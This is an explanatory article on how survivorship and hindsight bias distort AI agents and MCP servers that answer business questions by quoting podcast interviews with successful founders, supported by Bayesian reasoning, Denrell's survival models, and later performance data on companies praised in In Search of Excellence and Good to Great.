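# Survivorship and hindsight bias in AI advice built on quotes from successful practitioners

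## How do AI agents come to quote successful practitioners?

Some AI systems answer questions about business and careers by searching a collection of interviews with successful people and quoting what they said. For example, a founder who asks how to price a product might get a quotation from a named executive, with a timestamp for the podcast it came from. Even if the quotation is exact, survivorship bias and hindsight bias, which both long predate AI, can make the advice misleading.

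Survivorship bias is error from studying only the cases that came through a selection, such as companies that still exist. Interviews with the heads of surviving companies about whether bold bets pay off leave out the people whose bold bets ruined their companies. Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know an outcome, to see it as having been more predictable than it was. A founder whose gamble worked may sincerely remember it as a sound plan. Checking quotations against the recordings doesn't detect either bias, because survivorship bias affects who is interviewed and hindsight bias affects what they say.

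### The machinery

A language model on its own writes answers from patterns it learned in training. An agent is a language model that can also use tools, such as a search of an archive, to carry out a task. The archive here is a fixed collection of interviews, quotes or extracted lessons. Most of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model to use in writing its answer.

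The Information reported that Chris Williamson, who hosts the podcast *Modern Wisdom*, was planning a private version of such an agent. He had hired a software engineer to gather the show's transcripts, along with blog posts and other material. His staff would put them in a vector database, which stores each passage as a long list of numbers that represent its meaning, so a search about layoffs can return a passage about letting people go. A language model (GPT-4o, in the example given) would then answer questions from the database.

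The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024, turned such private projects into a small industry. An MCP server is a program that uses the protocol to offer data or tools to AI agents. The programming podcast Talk Python to Me runs one so that AI assistants can query its episodes, guests and transcripts. Developers like MCP because they can build a server once and use it in several applications. In an interview with the protocol's co-creator, the interviewer for the venture capital firm a16z described making a single server for sending email and using it in three applications. Anyone with a folder of interview transcripts can build a server for them in the same way.

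### The archives and the tools built on them

The folder that most of these developers used belongs to Lenny Rachitsky, a former product lead at Airbnb who writes a newsletter and hosts *Lenny's Podcast*, mainly for people who decide what software companies build. In its description on TuneIn, the show advertises interviews with "world-class product leaders and growth experts" and "concrete, actionable, and tactical advice".

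Rachitsky describes the release in an introduction to Shih's *How I built LennyRPG* (2026), an account of turning the transcripts into a video game. Rachitsky first shared all the transcripts on social media "on a whim", and people used them to build more than 50 projects, including a Twitter bot and a set of parenting tips drawn from product management. On March 17, 2026, Rachitsky released the newsletter archive and the transcripts as files that AI tools can easily read, along with an official MCP server. SourcePulse's *lennys-newsletterpodcastdata* lists 349 newsletter posts and 289 transcripts in the paid archive, and 10 posts and 50 transcripts in the free one. An agent working for a free subscriber therefore searches 50 interviews that somebody selected from the 289.

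Independent developers built their own servers before the official one appeared. One of these, Lenny's Wisdom, covers only 20 episodes. According to Glama's *Lenny's Wisdom MCP Server* (2026), an entry in a public directory of such servers, its makers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reduce about 320,000 words of conversation to some 280 insights. Each insight comes with a verbatim quotation, a timestamp, topic tags and a flag for whether a reader can act on it. The server has nine tools for retrieving them. One compares the views of several guests, another filters for tactics that a reader can use at once, and a third, get_advice_for_situation, takes a description of a situation, such as starting as head of product at a new company, and returns advice from several leaders.

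The makers call the guests "tech titan guests" and offer to extend a model's reasoning with "the minds of the most successful leaders in tech". They contrast this with the "generic responses" that a model gives to a loose request for frameworks. The list of 20 is more mixed than these descriptions suggest. It includes founders such as Brian Chesky of Airbnb and Drew Houston of Dropbox, but also people known mainly for teaching a method, such as April Dunford on positioning and Annie Duke on decisions under uncertainty.

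Echomindr is marketed in almost the same way but uses a different archive. G2's *Echomindr* describes a database of over 3,500 founder quotes, decisions and outcomes from more than 340 podcast episodes, which an agent can search by situation. The selling point is "structured, verbatim founder experiences — not generic advice". Echomindr's own code page advertises real founder experiences "from 100+ podcasts". If that means 100 different shows, the archive holds about three episodes from each, and a person or a program chose which ones to include. The service was still in the MCPBundles directory on November 21, 2026, but users had to sign in to see its tools.

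Echomindr deserves some credit for including outcomes, since most similar tools store only advice and stories. Readers could at least weigh those outcomes, but they come only from founders whom podcasts wanted to interview.

These developers use "generic" to mean advice with no person behind it. Their complaint is fair, because a user can look up what a named guest said at a given minute but can't look up the source of a sentence that a model composed from training. But the complaint covers only whether advice is specific and traceable, and such advice can still come from an unrepresentative speaker.

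Similar products now draw on other kinds of material. *Founders*, a podcast about the biographies of entrepreneurs, offers a system named Ask Sage, which Founders' *My Conversation with Brad Jacobs* advertises as built from over 400 biographies of "history's greatest founders". By July 2026 the host, David Senra, had read 415 such books, which Fortune (2026) described as being about "the most successful operators in history". MasterClass sells voice conversations with AI personas, which it advertises as "the AI of the world's best". Fortune (2025) reported that users could call or text the persona of the investor Mark Cuban at any hour for business advice. MasterClass' *Conversation Accuracy* describes these conversations as rooted in the instructors' knowledge and "lived experiences". Because a persona talks as the expert, its statements are harder to trace than a timestamped quotation.

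Some newer tools describe themselves in the language of research. Product Hunt's *Signal Fifteen* advertises "evidence-backed startup ideas", where the evidence is podcasts from investors and founders. According to Glama's *Get Strategic Advice (SCR Format)*, a server named Mikensey writes consultant-style strategy memos "grounded in real industry data from 53 podcast episodes". The supply of practitioner material is likely to grow. Michelle's *Gooru AI Launches Platform To Turn Human Expertise Into Digital Assistants* (November 2026) reports on a startup that helps entrepreneurs and organizations turn their own expertise into digital assistants.

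### One question, from the user to the answer

Suppose a founder asks an AI agent whether their new company should bet everything on one product. The example that follows is based on the documentation of several tools, not on a real session.

The agent first decides whether to search at all, based on a short description attached to each tool. For one of the simpler servers on Rachitsky's archive, Glama reproduces a description with the instruction to use the search "to find what product leaders and experts have said about specific topics". The founder wanted to know what a new company should do, which depends on how such bets usually turn out, but the agent searches for what leaders have said about them.

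It then writes a search query, perhaps "single product focus early stage". What happens next varies by tool. The simpler server, which Glama's *Lenny's Podcast MCP* documents, looks for matching keywords in 284 full transcripts. A guest who talked about "doing one thing well" might not surface, because the words differ. A more elaborate tool, the subject of Glama's *Lenny RAG MCP Server*, searches by meaning. It converts the query into a list of 384 numbers, does the same in advance for everything in its archive, and looks for the stored lists that lie closest. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

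score(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

Here q and p are the lists of numbers that represent the query and a stored passage. The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products, and the bottom corrects for their lengths. A score near 1 means the query and passage are about much the same thing. This kind of search engine is built only to find passages that are on topic, so the formula doesn't account for whether the advice worked, how many companies tried it, or how many of those closed.

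The search returns five results unless the agent asks for more, each with a score and a reference to its episode. The agent can then open the chapter containing a result and read its summary, insights, examples and original transcript. Each example has a "lesson" field, so a story about a company that staked everything on one product comes with a stated moral.

In the last step, the agent writes its answer. Pkg Stats' *Lenny for Claude* documents another tool on the same archive and includes a sample answer about whether to put a new AI feature behind a paywall or give it away. The sample presents three guests, each with a headline, employer, quotation and timestamp. It attributes to Logan Kilpatrick the advice to give away the impressive part and charge for the workflow around it. It attributes to Dharmesh Shah the claim that free users improve the product for those who pay, and to Elena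 Verna the advice to let everyone try the feature and charge by usage or team size. The sample shows the format but doesn't prove that the three people used those words.

All three lean towards free access, and nobody in the sample describes a company that gave its AI feature away and could not cover the computing bill. In the list of key takeaways that follows the quotations, the three people's opinions become an unattributed rule, "Free AI = adoption flywheel".

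An answer to the one-product question would probably follow the same pattern, citing three or so guests, most of them in favor of concentration, and then giving a general rule about focus. Senra's archive would tilt the answer further toward concentration. In Sequoia Capital's *David Senra*, he is asked what 400-odd founders have in common and answers with one word, "focus".

Lenny for Claude has an optional setting for programmers that makes the agent search the archive whenever it starts to plan a piece of work. The agent is told to present the top three to five insights and then "incorporate them into your planning". A testimonial, meaning a practitioner's own account of what they did and why it worked, can therefore shape a plan even when the user didn't ask for advice.

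### Where selection enters

Everything that has happened to companies with one product is filtered six times, by people or by other processes, before three quotations appear on the founder's screen.

Market success narrows the pool of practitioners before anyone records an interview. Some companies that bet on one product grew large, some stayed small, and many closed. Only the first group reliably produces guests like those Lenny for Claude recommends as "product leaders at Stripe, Airbnb, Figma".

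The host then chooses the guests. The show promises interviews with world-class leaders, so the host has to book them, and the episode titles often give the reason for the booking. One episode from November 2026 is about the intern who "built the growth engine behind this $2B AI company". Because the valuation is in the title, the host, guest and listener all know the outcome before the interview starts. Guests do talk about their mistakes, and the archive has an episode on failures, but a person who describes a mistake on this podcast has usually gone on to do well. Tool makers select again when they take 20 of the roughly 300 episodes.

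An interview guest describes a decision from memory, sometimes years later, and chooses which parts to share publicly. The guest may leave things out because of loyalty to old colleagues, legal caution or the wish to tell a good story. The host's questions can also narrow the account. A guest asked to explain how a company grew will describe what the company did, even if it grew partly because a competitor stumbled.

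Extraction leaves material out much more visibly. Lenny's Wisdom keeps some 280 insights from 320,000 words, or about one for every 1,100 words spoken. The Lenny RAG server defines the material to extract from a transcript as an "actionable insight or contrarian take". Its developer set a minimum of 15 insights and 10 examples per episode, and the software calls for a manual review if an episode falls short. If a conversation contains only four insights worth knowing, the model has to find eleven more to reach the minimum. A remark such as "we tried it, it worked, and I still don't know why" is neither actionable nor contrarian, so it has no obvious place in the extracted material. The software also guesses the names of companies that guests leave unnamed and marks each guess with a level of confidence. For example, "one ride-sharing company" becomes probably Uber or Lyft.

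People have always trimmed interviews. The programmer Simon Willison, a guest on the show in 2026, noted that a 48-second clip, under one percent of a conversation lasting an hour and 40 minutes, had drawn over 1.1 million views (Willison, 2026). Trimming a whole archive is now cheap. The Lenny RAG developer estimates that processing all 299 transcripts cost between six and nine dollars, so anybody can make their own selection from them. Some tools keep the full text available. The keyword server searches whole transcripts, and Lenny RAG lets the agent retrieve the original passage but doesn't require it.

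The Lenny RAG archive holds about 21,500 topics, insights and examples, and its default search returns the five ranked highest. Small differences in wording can change which five. For a founder, "Should we bet everything on one product?" and "When should we add a second product?" are nearly the same question, but they lie close to different passages. Topic labels also affect what an agent finds. Lenny for Claude sorts its 6,400 pieces of advice under 16 topics, with 4,546 pieces tagged "execution" and 173 tagged "pricing". No topic covers failure, shutting down or giving up on a product, so an agent can't browse for advice on those by topic. *Lenny's Podcast Transcripts*, the documentation for one server, describes links between entries that contradict or corroborate each other. An agent could use these links to find a guest who disagrees, but only if it decides to look for one.

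Finally, the agent chooses what to quote from the passages the search returned. It may receive five and quote three, and the two it drops may be the ones that don't fit its answer. It also decides how much of each passage to quote, and whether the takeaway includes a condition the guest attached, such as "this was before we had any competitors". The founder doesn't see what the agent left out unless they open the transcripts.

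A user with access to the transcripts can check some of this by comparing an extracted insight with its source, rerunning a search in different words, or counting how many guests disagreed with the one the agent quoted. But no file in the archive records the companies that closed before a host thought of calling them, so the user can't check for them this way.

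## What can be learned from successes alone?

Interviews with successful people can show, at best, how many of them used a practice. A founder deciding whether to adopt it needs to know how likely a company that uses it is to succeed. Jerker Denrell, who taught organizational behavior at Stanford's business school, explained the difference to students using the example of toothbrushing, as reported in Krakovsky (2004). Nearly all successful executives brush their teeth, but we know this doesn't explain their success because unsuccessful people brush their teeth too.

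The unsuccessful users of most business practices go unseen. Studying only the successful ones is an error that social scientists call "selection on the outcome", or choosing cases by the result one wants to explain. Farrell (2003), in *Selection bias*, uses the example of risk-taking. To find out whether taking risks leads to success, a researcher needs firms that take risks and firms that avoid them, including successes and failures of both kinds. A researcher who studies only successful risk-takers can't rule out that far more risk-takers failed.

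### When successes are informative

There is an exception. Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, a paper built around a betting experiment, work it out in an appendix. Their example is whether founders who dropped out of college succeed more often than founders who graduated. If P(success | dropout) stands for the chance that a founder succeeds, given that they dropped out, the question is whether

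P(success | dropout) > P(success | graduate)

Interviews with successful founders can't supply either number. Bayes' theorem, which turns a conditional probability around, expresses the left side in terms of something they might supply:

P(success | dropout) = P(dropout | success) × P(success) / P(dropout)

The same rule applies to graduates. P(success) then appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels. Since every founder in the example is either a dropout or a graduate, the graduates' share is one minus the dropouts' share, which leaves

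P(dropout | success) / P(dropout) > (1 − P(dropout | success)) / (1 − P(dropout))

Multiplying out and removing the term common to both sides gives

P(dropout | success) > P(dropout)

Dropouts succeed more often than graduates if and only if dropouts are more common among successful founders than among all founders. Toothbrushing fails this test because nearly everyone in both groups does it.

The test requires a representative sample of successes for the left side and the practice's frequency in the whole population for the right side. The paper's main text instead gives the requirement as the base rate of success, which is how often success occurs in the whole population, including cases nobody interviewed. The appendix shows that this rate cancels out of the comparison, but the chance of success for someone who follows the practice still depends on it. Lifchits and colleagues cite rough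 estimates that one startup in 1,000 reaches a billion-dollar valuation. If dropouts were twice as common among the founders of those companies as among all founders, a dropout founder's chance would be two in 1,000.

It can be hard to determine how common a practice is. Lifchits and colleagues looked at what a quick online search would show about college dropout rates. One article reported that 57% of students hadn't finished college after six years but that only 33% had dropped out entirely. It put the dropout rate at 43% for community colleges and 2% for Harvard. Suppose a fair sample of successful founders contained 30% dropouts. Dropping out would look like a great advantage compared with Harvard's rate but a handicap compared with the community college rate. The relevant rate is the one among people who start companies, which neither figure measures.

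Interview archives meet neither condition. Hosts invite successful people who are famous, articulate or available, so the guests aren't a fair sample even of successes. Interviews also don't show how many companies in general bet everything on one product, so that number would have to come from another source.

Even a reader who had both numbers would learn only that a practice and success go together. Rich companies can afford free lunches, so free lunches may well be more common at successful companies even if they didn't cause any of the success.

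### Two thousand firms

A practice can pass the Bayes test and still be no better than the alternative. Take 2,000 imaginary firms, half of them bold and half cautious:

| | Earn 10 | Earn 1 | Earn 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bold firms | 100 | 0 | 900 | 1 |
| 1,000 cautious firms | 10 | 900 | 90 | 1 |

Each group earns 1,000 in total, so the average firm earns 1 either way. A podcast that interviews all the firms earning 10, and only those, has 110 guests, of whom 100 (91%) were bold. Bold firms make up only half the population, so boldness passes the test. The conclusion is correct, but only about the chance of earning 10, which was 10% for a bold firm and 1% for a cautious one.

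Bold firms earned the same on average as the others, so a listener who concludes that boldness pays better is wrong. Bold firms also earned nothing ten times as often, 900 against 90. An investor with money in hundreds of firms could reasonably be indifferent between the two groups, but a founder has only one company, and a bold strategy gives it a nine in ten chance of earning nothing.

The advice also depends on how successful a firm must be to get invited. If the podcast invited every one of the same 2,000 firms that earned anything, it would have 1,010 guests, and 910 of them (90%) would have been cautious. Listeners would then hear mostly praise for caution.

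### Why risk looks good among survivors

Denrell showed in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) that comparing the earnings of bold and cautious firms can mislead even when the comparison includes every firm still in business, not just the stars. If the firms in the table that earned nothing have closed, the surviving bold firms earn 10 on average and the surviving cautious firms about 1.1. Boldness then seems to multiply earnings by about nine, although it has no effect on average earnings when the closed firms are included.

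Denrell, Fang and Liu (2015), in *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences*, restate the model in a general form. Each firm's performance, P, is a random draw from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The curve has a mean, which stands for how well firms of that kind do on average, and a variance, which stands for how widely their results spread. A risky practice widens the spread and leaves the mean where it was. Every firm whose performance falls below a threshold, c, then closes. An observer who arrives later can measure only the average performance of the survivors:

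E[P | P > c]

This quantity rises with the variance. Higher variance puts more firms far above and far below the mean, but those far below have closed, so only those far above affect what the observer sees.

Suppose steady and risky firms both have a true mean of 0, with standard deviations (the square root of the variance) of 1 and 3, and firms close if they fall below −1. About 16% of the steady firms and 37% of the risky ones close. The steady survivors average about 0.3, and the risky survivors about 1.8. Even if the practice were harmful and lowered the risky firms' true mean to −0.5, their survivors would still average about 1.6 and look much better managed than the steady ones.

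Not every practice benefits in this way. If a practice raises the mean without changing the spread, its users still look better among survivors, though by less than the true difference. The distortion is greatest for practices that increase the spread. For example, according to Denrell's 2003 paper, observers of existing organizations will tend to find that unreliable practices beat reliable ones, that acting without information beats acting with it, and that concentrating resources beats diversifying.

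The founder with one product was asking about concentrating resources. Krakovsky reports that Denrell used the same advice, to focus on a single core business, as an example. Popular business books credit focus for the success of many companies, but Denrell pointed to Kodak and Xerox and said that some companies with one main product do very badly over time. So we would expect to hear David Senra's one-word answer about successful founders, "focus", whether focus raises average results or only makes results more extreme.

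Denrell got the idea in a seminar on people who had started several companies. The presenter described them as unusually persistent and good at winning support from skeptics. Denrell thought a person would also need these qualities "in order to fail spectacularly". Someone who gives up early on a bad idea, or can't persuade anybody to fund it, loses much less.

Testimonials about hardship deserve similar suspicion. Founders often say that tough competitors made their company stronger, and some evidence seems to support them. According to Denrell, Fang and Liu, William Barnett's studies found that organizations exposed to more competition later became more viable, which Barnett attributed partly to learning. But the survivors could also be stronger without having learned anything. Suppose competition merely pushes firms into moves with unpredictable results, half of them good and half bad.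 Firms that made bad moves are more likely to close, so those that remain are stronger on average than firms that faced no competition. A founder whose company survived would have trouble telling which explanation applied to it.

Selecting the very best performers makes variance matter even more. *A normative theory of luck* (2023) describes a 1991 model by the organization theorist James March, in which firms that differ in average performance and variance compete for first place. As the number of competitors grows, a high average matters less, and in a very large field the winner is probably the firm with the highest variance, even if its average is poor. A host who looks for the most successful company in a crowded market is selecting a winner in the same way.

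### Choosing the feature as well

The argument so far depends on the successes being a complete set, or at least a fair sample of one. But writers of success stories usually pick a trait and then find successful people who have it. Lifchits and colleagues call this selection on the independent variable. The examples are then selected for the trait as well as for success.

Lifchits and colleagues illustrate the combination with a small invented population. Only six of its 17 successes have a certain feature, and the feature is more common among the failures. But a story presents just five of the successes, four of whom have the feature, so it looks like a key to success. Because the story leaves out the failures, readers can't see how common the feature is among them, and the choice of those five hides how uncommon it is even among successes.

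One real example in the paper is Malcolm Gladwell's suggestion, in *David and Goliath*, that an extraordinarily high number of successful entrepreneurs are dyslexic. The evidence was one survey of entrepreneurs who were easy to reach, and 7% responded. Millions of Americans may have dyslexia and thousands of business people are successful, so a writer could find successful dyslexics whether dyslexia helped, hindered or made no difference.

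A writer can also start with any small group of successful people and find a trait they share. Suppose the writer compares five founders on 100 yes-or-no traits, such as rising early or having changed careers, and that half of all people have each trait, independently of the others. The chance that all five founders have a given trait is one in 32. On average, about three of the 100 traits will be common to all five by chance, and the probability of at least one is 96%. With three founders, the number in the sample answer from Lenny for Claude, the average rises to 12.5.

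An agent that searches an archive selects this way automatically. If it searches for "single product focus", it mostly finds guests who talked about focusing on one product. If 30 guests in an archive credit focus and 60 credit having several products, the top five results could easily all come from the 30. A founder reading the answer would see successful people agreeing on focus, even though two thirds of those with a view credited having several products. The left side of the Bayes test, the practice's share among successes, can't be estimated from results that the query has filtered for the practice.

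Lifchits and colleagues draw the same conclusion about the examples in their own experiment. Because they chose the examples for the founders' education, readers could validly infer only that the share of dropouts among successful founders isn't zero.

### The most successful and the most skilled

Someone could accept all this and still prefer to hear from the most successful people available. They might argue that even if these people's practices prove nothing, they are surely the best at what they do, so their judgment is worth having.

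In a 2012 model by Denrell and Chengwei Liu, which *A normative theory of luck* summarizes, performance depends on merit and on how strongly early results reinforce themselves. For example, a song that happens to sell well in its first week gets more airplay, which sells more copies. Because merit varies fairly little between competitors and the strength of reinforcement varies a lot, a very high result suggests strong reinforcement of early luck more than very high merit. The people with the highest expected merit in the model are the "second best", who did very well but not spectacularly.

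A related simulation in *When More Selection Is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) shows how this can happen even without a separate reinforcement mechanism. It starts with 50 firms, each equally likely to have high skill (1) or low skill (0). A firm's performance is its skill plus its luck, which is set once, when the firm enters the market. In every period the worst 10% of firms close and new ones replace them. When luck came from a normal distribution, the proportion of highly skilled firms rose over time. When it came from a long-tailed distribution, in which extreme luck is rare but not negligible, the proportion rose at first and then fell back almost to 50%. Firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20.

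When luck has a long-tailed distribution, extreme success can be weaker evidence of skill than moderate success. Under the distribution that Denrell and colleagues used, Bayes' theorem gives a firm with a performance of 2 a 71% chance of being highly skilled. The chance falls to 55% at a performance of 10 and to barely above 50% at 100. An extra point of skill makes a performance of 2 considerably more likely, but a firm needs enormous luck to reach 100 with or without that point. If luck were normally distributed, the chance would instead rise with performance, from 82% at 2 to almost certainty at 10.

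According to *A normative theory of luck*, Liu analyzed 8,297 acts in the US Billboard 100 from 1980 to 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak at about 40 to 45 on average. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted position for their next single. The same article cites a study by Keuschnigg and colleagues in which the highest earners had lower average cognitive ability than people who earned somewhat less. Neither result measures skill directly, since a follow-up single can do poorly for many reasons and cognitive ability is only part of being good at a job.

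The result also has limits. When Denrell and colleagues let firms draw new luck in every period, the longest survivors were the most skilled, even with a long-tailed distribution, because each period was then a fresh test. Where the decline did occur, the proportion of skilled firms among the oldest fell only to about that among new entrants, so the oldest firms were no worse than a firm chosen at random. The result applies best where the effects of early luck can last for years. Software is plausibly such a market, because people join the networks and buy the tools that others already use. That gives a founder some reason to prefer a guest who has built three moderately successful companies over one who has built a single very large one.

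### What one case can prove

Commoncog's *Stop Worrying About Survivorship Bias With This One Weird Trick*, an essay written at the end of 2025 for investors and business operators, recommends collecting success stories without drawing lessons from them, which avoids most of these problems. A reader can conclude at most that "this is something that can happen". The essay's example is Claude Code, a programming tool that Anthropic launched in early 2025 without a launch video, when many AI startups thought they needed one. The tool became a huge success, which shows that a product can succeed without a launch video. It doesn't show that videos are useless, or that Anthropic wouldn't have done even better with one.

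One genuine counterexample refutes a claim that something never works, however the example was chosen. A founder who believes that every startup needs several products can therefore learn from a guest who succeeded with only one. Commoncog also draws on research by Rand Spiro, who found that expert doctors match a new patient against fragments of many earlier cases, because the same disease can look different from one patient to the next. On this view, a varied archive of interviews prepares the reader for more situations.

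The essay makes a weaker case for trusting the method. It argues that Warren Buffett, Charlie Munger, Bill Gates and others read a great deal of business history, and that people so accomplished must have found a way around survivorship bias. But this argument also selects on the outcome, because the essay doesn't count the avid readers of business history whose investments did badly. The comparison with doctors gives the method only limited support, since doctors can also consult trials that record how many patients a treatment failed to help.

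Commoncog's method also requires restraint in drawing lessons from cases, which is difficult with the AI tools because they usually present a case with its lesson attached. Under this method, three guests who succeeded with a single product would show only that it is possible. The founder had asked whether to do it, and that depends on how often it fails and what the founder would lose if it did.

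## Did the best-known studies of successful companies hold up?

Business bestsellers offered advice drawn from selected successes decades before AI agents did. Two of the most influential are *In Search of Excellence* (1982), by Tom Peters and Robert Waterman of the consulting firm McKinsey, and *Good to Great* (2001), by the management writer Jim Collins. All three men would have told the founder with one product to focus, advice that Peters and Waterman phrased as "stick to the knitting" and Collins called the "Hedgehog Concept". They also named the companies they admired, so other researchers could track how those companies performed afterward.

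### The excellent companies after 1980

Peters and Waterman began with companies that business people, consultants, journalists and academics considered innovative and excellent. They studied 62 of these and kept the 43 that met all their criteria, including six measures of growth, profitability and market value for 1961 to 1980. From archives, press reports and interviews, they identified eight practices that the 43 seemed to share, such as a bias for action and staying close to customers. Phil Rosenzweig (2007), in *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance*, points out that they had selected companies by outcome, since all 43 were outstanding.

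According to Business History Today (2007), *BusinessWeek* reported in November 1984 that a third of the 43 companies were in financial difficulty. Johnson, Natarajan and Rappaport (1985), in *Shareholder Returns and Corporate Excellence*, concluded that the companies hadn't created superior wealth for their shareholders.

In an article that borrowed the title of the book *In Search of Excellence*, the investment manager Michelle Clayman (1987) followed 29 of the book's companies from 1981 to 1985. These were those that had complete data and still traded separately at the end of the period. Compared with the previous five years, 27 of the 29 had slower growth in equity and 24 earned less on their capital. Their average return on equity fell from 19.1% to 12.9%, and 18 of the 29 shares did worse than the S&P 500.

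Clayman then picked 39 S&P 500 companies that had ranked in the bottom third on all six measures in 1976–80. Shares in 25 of them beat the index over the next five years. A portfolio split equally among all 39 beat it by 12.4% a year, while the excellent portfolio beat it by 1.1%.

The excellent companies were still the better businesses. They earned 10.7% on their capital, against 1.7% for the bad companies, though a few disastrous results lowered that second average. Clayman's abstract refers to "widespread improvement" among the bad companies, but the detailed figures show it in only one measure, the ratio of a company's market value to its book value, which rose at 36 of the 39. Twenty of the 39 earned less on their capital than before. Clayman's explanation is that investors had expected too much of the excellent companies and too little of the others.

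A few shares also account for much of the gap. Shares in the toy maker Hasbro, one of the 39, returned about 34 times the original investment. When Clayman's figures are recalculated without Hasbro, the portfolio's lead over the index falls from 12.4% to about 6.7% a year. Without Wal-Mart, the excellent portfolio trails the index by about 1.3% a year. The comparison also has survivorship bias, because Clayman chose the 39 from companies that were still in business after the five years. Clayman acknowledged this but didn't think it serious, since a list drawn up in 1980 would have included future takeover targets as well as future bankruptcies.

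Clayman repeated the exercise for 1988–92 in *Excellence Revisited* (1994), and the investment result reversed. The good companies' shares returned 0.38% a month more than their market risk would predict, and the poor companies' shares returned slightly less. But as before, the good companies' financial ratios worsened and the poor companies' improved.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If results reflect both lasting strengths and luck, choosing the companies with the best results also selects for luck, which doesn't carry over. Clayman adds that high returns attract competitors, who drive them down. Some decline would therefore have followed even if the eight practices caused success. Rosenzweig accepts this point about *Built to Last* (1994), an earlier bestseller by Collins and Jerry Porras, but argues that its companies declined too quickly and in too many cases for the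 book to have found the causes of lasting success.

### From good to great, and afterwards

According to Rosenzweig, Collins's team looked for companies whose share returns had stayed near the market average for 15 years and then well above it for another 15. The team examined 1,435 companies that had been in the Fortune 500 between 1965 and 1995, found 11 that fit, and chose a comparison company from the same industry for each. An article also titled *Good to Great* reports that the project took 20 researchers and more than 15,000 hours. They read over 6,000 articles and conducted scores of interviews with managers. Collins concluded that the great companies had humble but determined leaders, hired the right people before choosing a direction, faced unpleasant facts, and stayed focused and disciplined.

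Two critiques appeared in the same journal in November 2008. In one, Bruce Niendorf and Kristine Beck argued that the book contained two fatal errors. According to the University of Wisconsin Oshkosh, where both taught, they saw no evidence that applying its principles elsewhere would produce "anything other than average results". They called the selection of companies a "classic example of data mining", or searching many cases for a pattern and treating the matches as a discovery.

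Bruce Resnick and Timothy Smunt made a similar complaint about how Collins picked the month each company's transformation began. In the passage quoted in Organizations and Markets' *Good to Great* (2008), they also object that Collins didn't test whether greatness lasted in later periods or adjust returns for risk. According to Wake Forest University's *Babcock professors scrutinize methodology in best-selling business book*, they concluded that either Collins had failed to find 11 great companies by the book's own standard or such greatness doesn't last.

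A rough calculation suggests that a search of this size could find many such companies by chance. Suppose management made no difference, and each company's yearly return varied randomly around the market's with a standard deviation of 20%. About 23% of companies would return between 80% and 125% as much as the market over the first 15 years, and about 8% would return at least three times as much over the next 15. Among 1,435 companies, about 25 would do both. Collins used different criteria, so this doesn't estimate how many of the 11 were lucky, but a list of 11 isn't enough to rule out luck.

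In a passage that a reader posted on the CFA Institute's site, Resnick and Smunt wrote that none of the 11 companies had a significantly positive alpha at the time, meaning a return beyond what its risk would explain. They took this to mean that share prices already reflected whatever abilities the managers had. The finding needs careful interpretation because a company can be very well run and still give new shareholders an ordinary return, as Clayman's figures also suggest. But Collins had used share returns to define greatness, so it was fair to test the companies on them.

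Findings on how the praised companies did later vary with the period and the measure used. The Conversation's *Huge success in business is largely based on luck* follows 50 companies from books about successful companies. Within five years of publication, 16 had failed and another 23 had fallen behind the S&P 500. Only five performed about as well as before. McKinsey's *What happened to the world's "greatest" companies?* reports better results, with odds of 52 to 48 that a praised company beat the market. However, twice as many trailed the market by more than 5% as beat it by that much. Portfolios of the companies still beat the market because a few shares, such as Wal-Mart and Intel, did extremely well.

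### How many great companies would chance produce?

Andrew Henderson of the University of Texas and Michael Raynor and Mumtaz Ahmed of the consulting firm Deloitte used data on more than 20,000 companies to try to estimate how many sustained records of high performance would occur by chance. Misunderstood Finance's *Business Success Is Mostly Luck And Not Managerial Excellence* (2009) reproduces one of their results. Of 856 companies with 11 years of records, 45 had ranked in the top tenth for performance in at least five of those years. The researchers calculated that chance alone would produce 37. So anyone who picked one of the 45 to write about would have an 82% chance of picking a company whose record needed no explanation beyond chance.

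*How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?* (Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed, 2012) models chance as a Markov chain, in which a company's rank next year depends only on its rank this year, with the same odds for every company. If every company instead had a fresh one-in-ten chance of a top ranking each year, only two or three of the 856 would get there five times. The researchers' figure is much higher because, in their model, one good year makes another more likely. Some of that carry-over could be luck, such as a hit product that keeps selling, and some could be good management that lasted a few years. A company that fails the test may have been well run for a time, but its record doesn't show that it was lastingly different from others.

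The 2012 paper also found more sustained high performers than chance predicts, but they are rare. In Deloitte's *You should be so lucky*, Raynor reports that fewer than 350 of 25,000 companies over 45 years had records that stood out from randomness. To stand out, a company needed at least ten years in the top tenth, and many success studies cover ten years or less. Collins studied 15 years of performance, but he measured total share returns, which two or three extraordinary years can lift.

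Raynor and Ahmed then wrote a success study of their own. According to Consulting Magazine's *The Three Rules* (2014), they identified 344 exceptional companies and spent five years looking, without success, for behavior that set them apart. Eventually they settled on three rules: "better before cheaper", "revenue before cost" and "there are no other rules" (Raynor and Ahmed, 2013). Their screen for luck was much stricter than Collins's. But rules found after so many failed attempts could also be a chance pattern, and they are too general to settle whether a startup should sell one product.

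### The halo effect

A researcher who had found truly exceptional companies would still need to learn what they did differently, and most descriptions of a company come from people who know how well it is doing. Rosenzweig, who taught strategy at the Swiss business school IMD and wrote *The Halo Effect* (2007), considers this the main flaw in the bestsellers. The psychologist Edward Thorndike identified the halo effect in 1920 as a tendency to infer specific qualities from a general impression. In business, that impression usually comes from financial results.

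Rosenzweig's example is the network equipment maker Cisco. In the late 1990s observers praised its strategy, handling of acquisitions and attention to customers. After the technology bubble burst, they criticized all three, although Rosenzweig argues that the company had hardly changed. Jerker Denrell likewise told Krakovsky that people call a decision visionary if it turns out well and reckless if it turns out badly.

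In an experiment Barry Staw published in 1975, students worked in groups for about 30 minutes. Staw told some groups, chosen at random, that they had done well and others that they had done badly, though the groups had performed about equally. Members who believed they had succeeded remembered a more cohesive group with better communication and more openness to change. A change in conditions can't explain that difference, as it might when critics turn against a strategy that suited a boom but not a slump.

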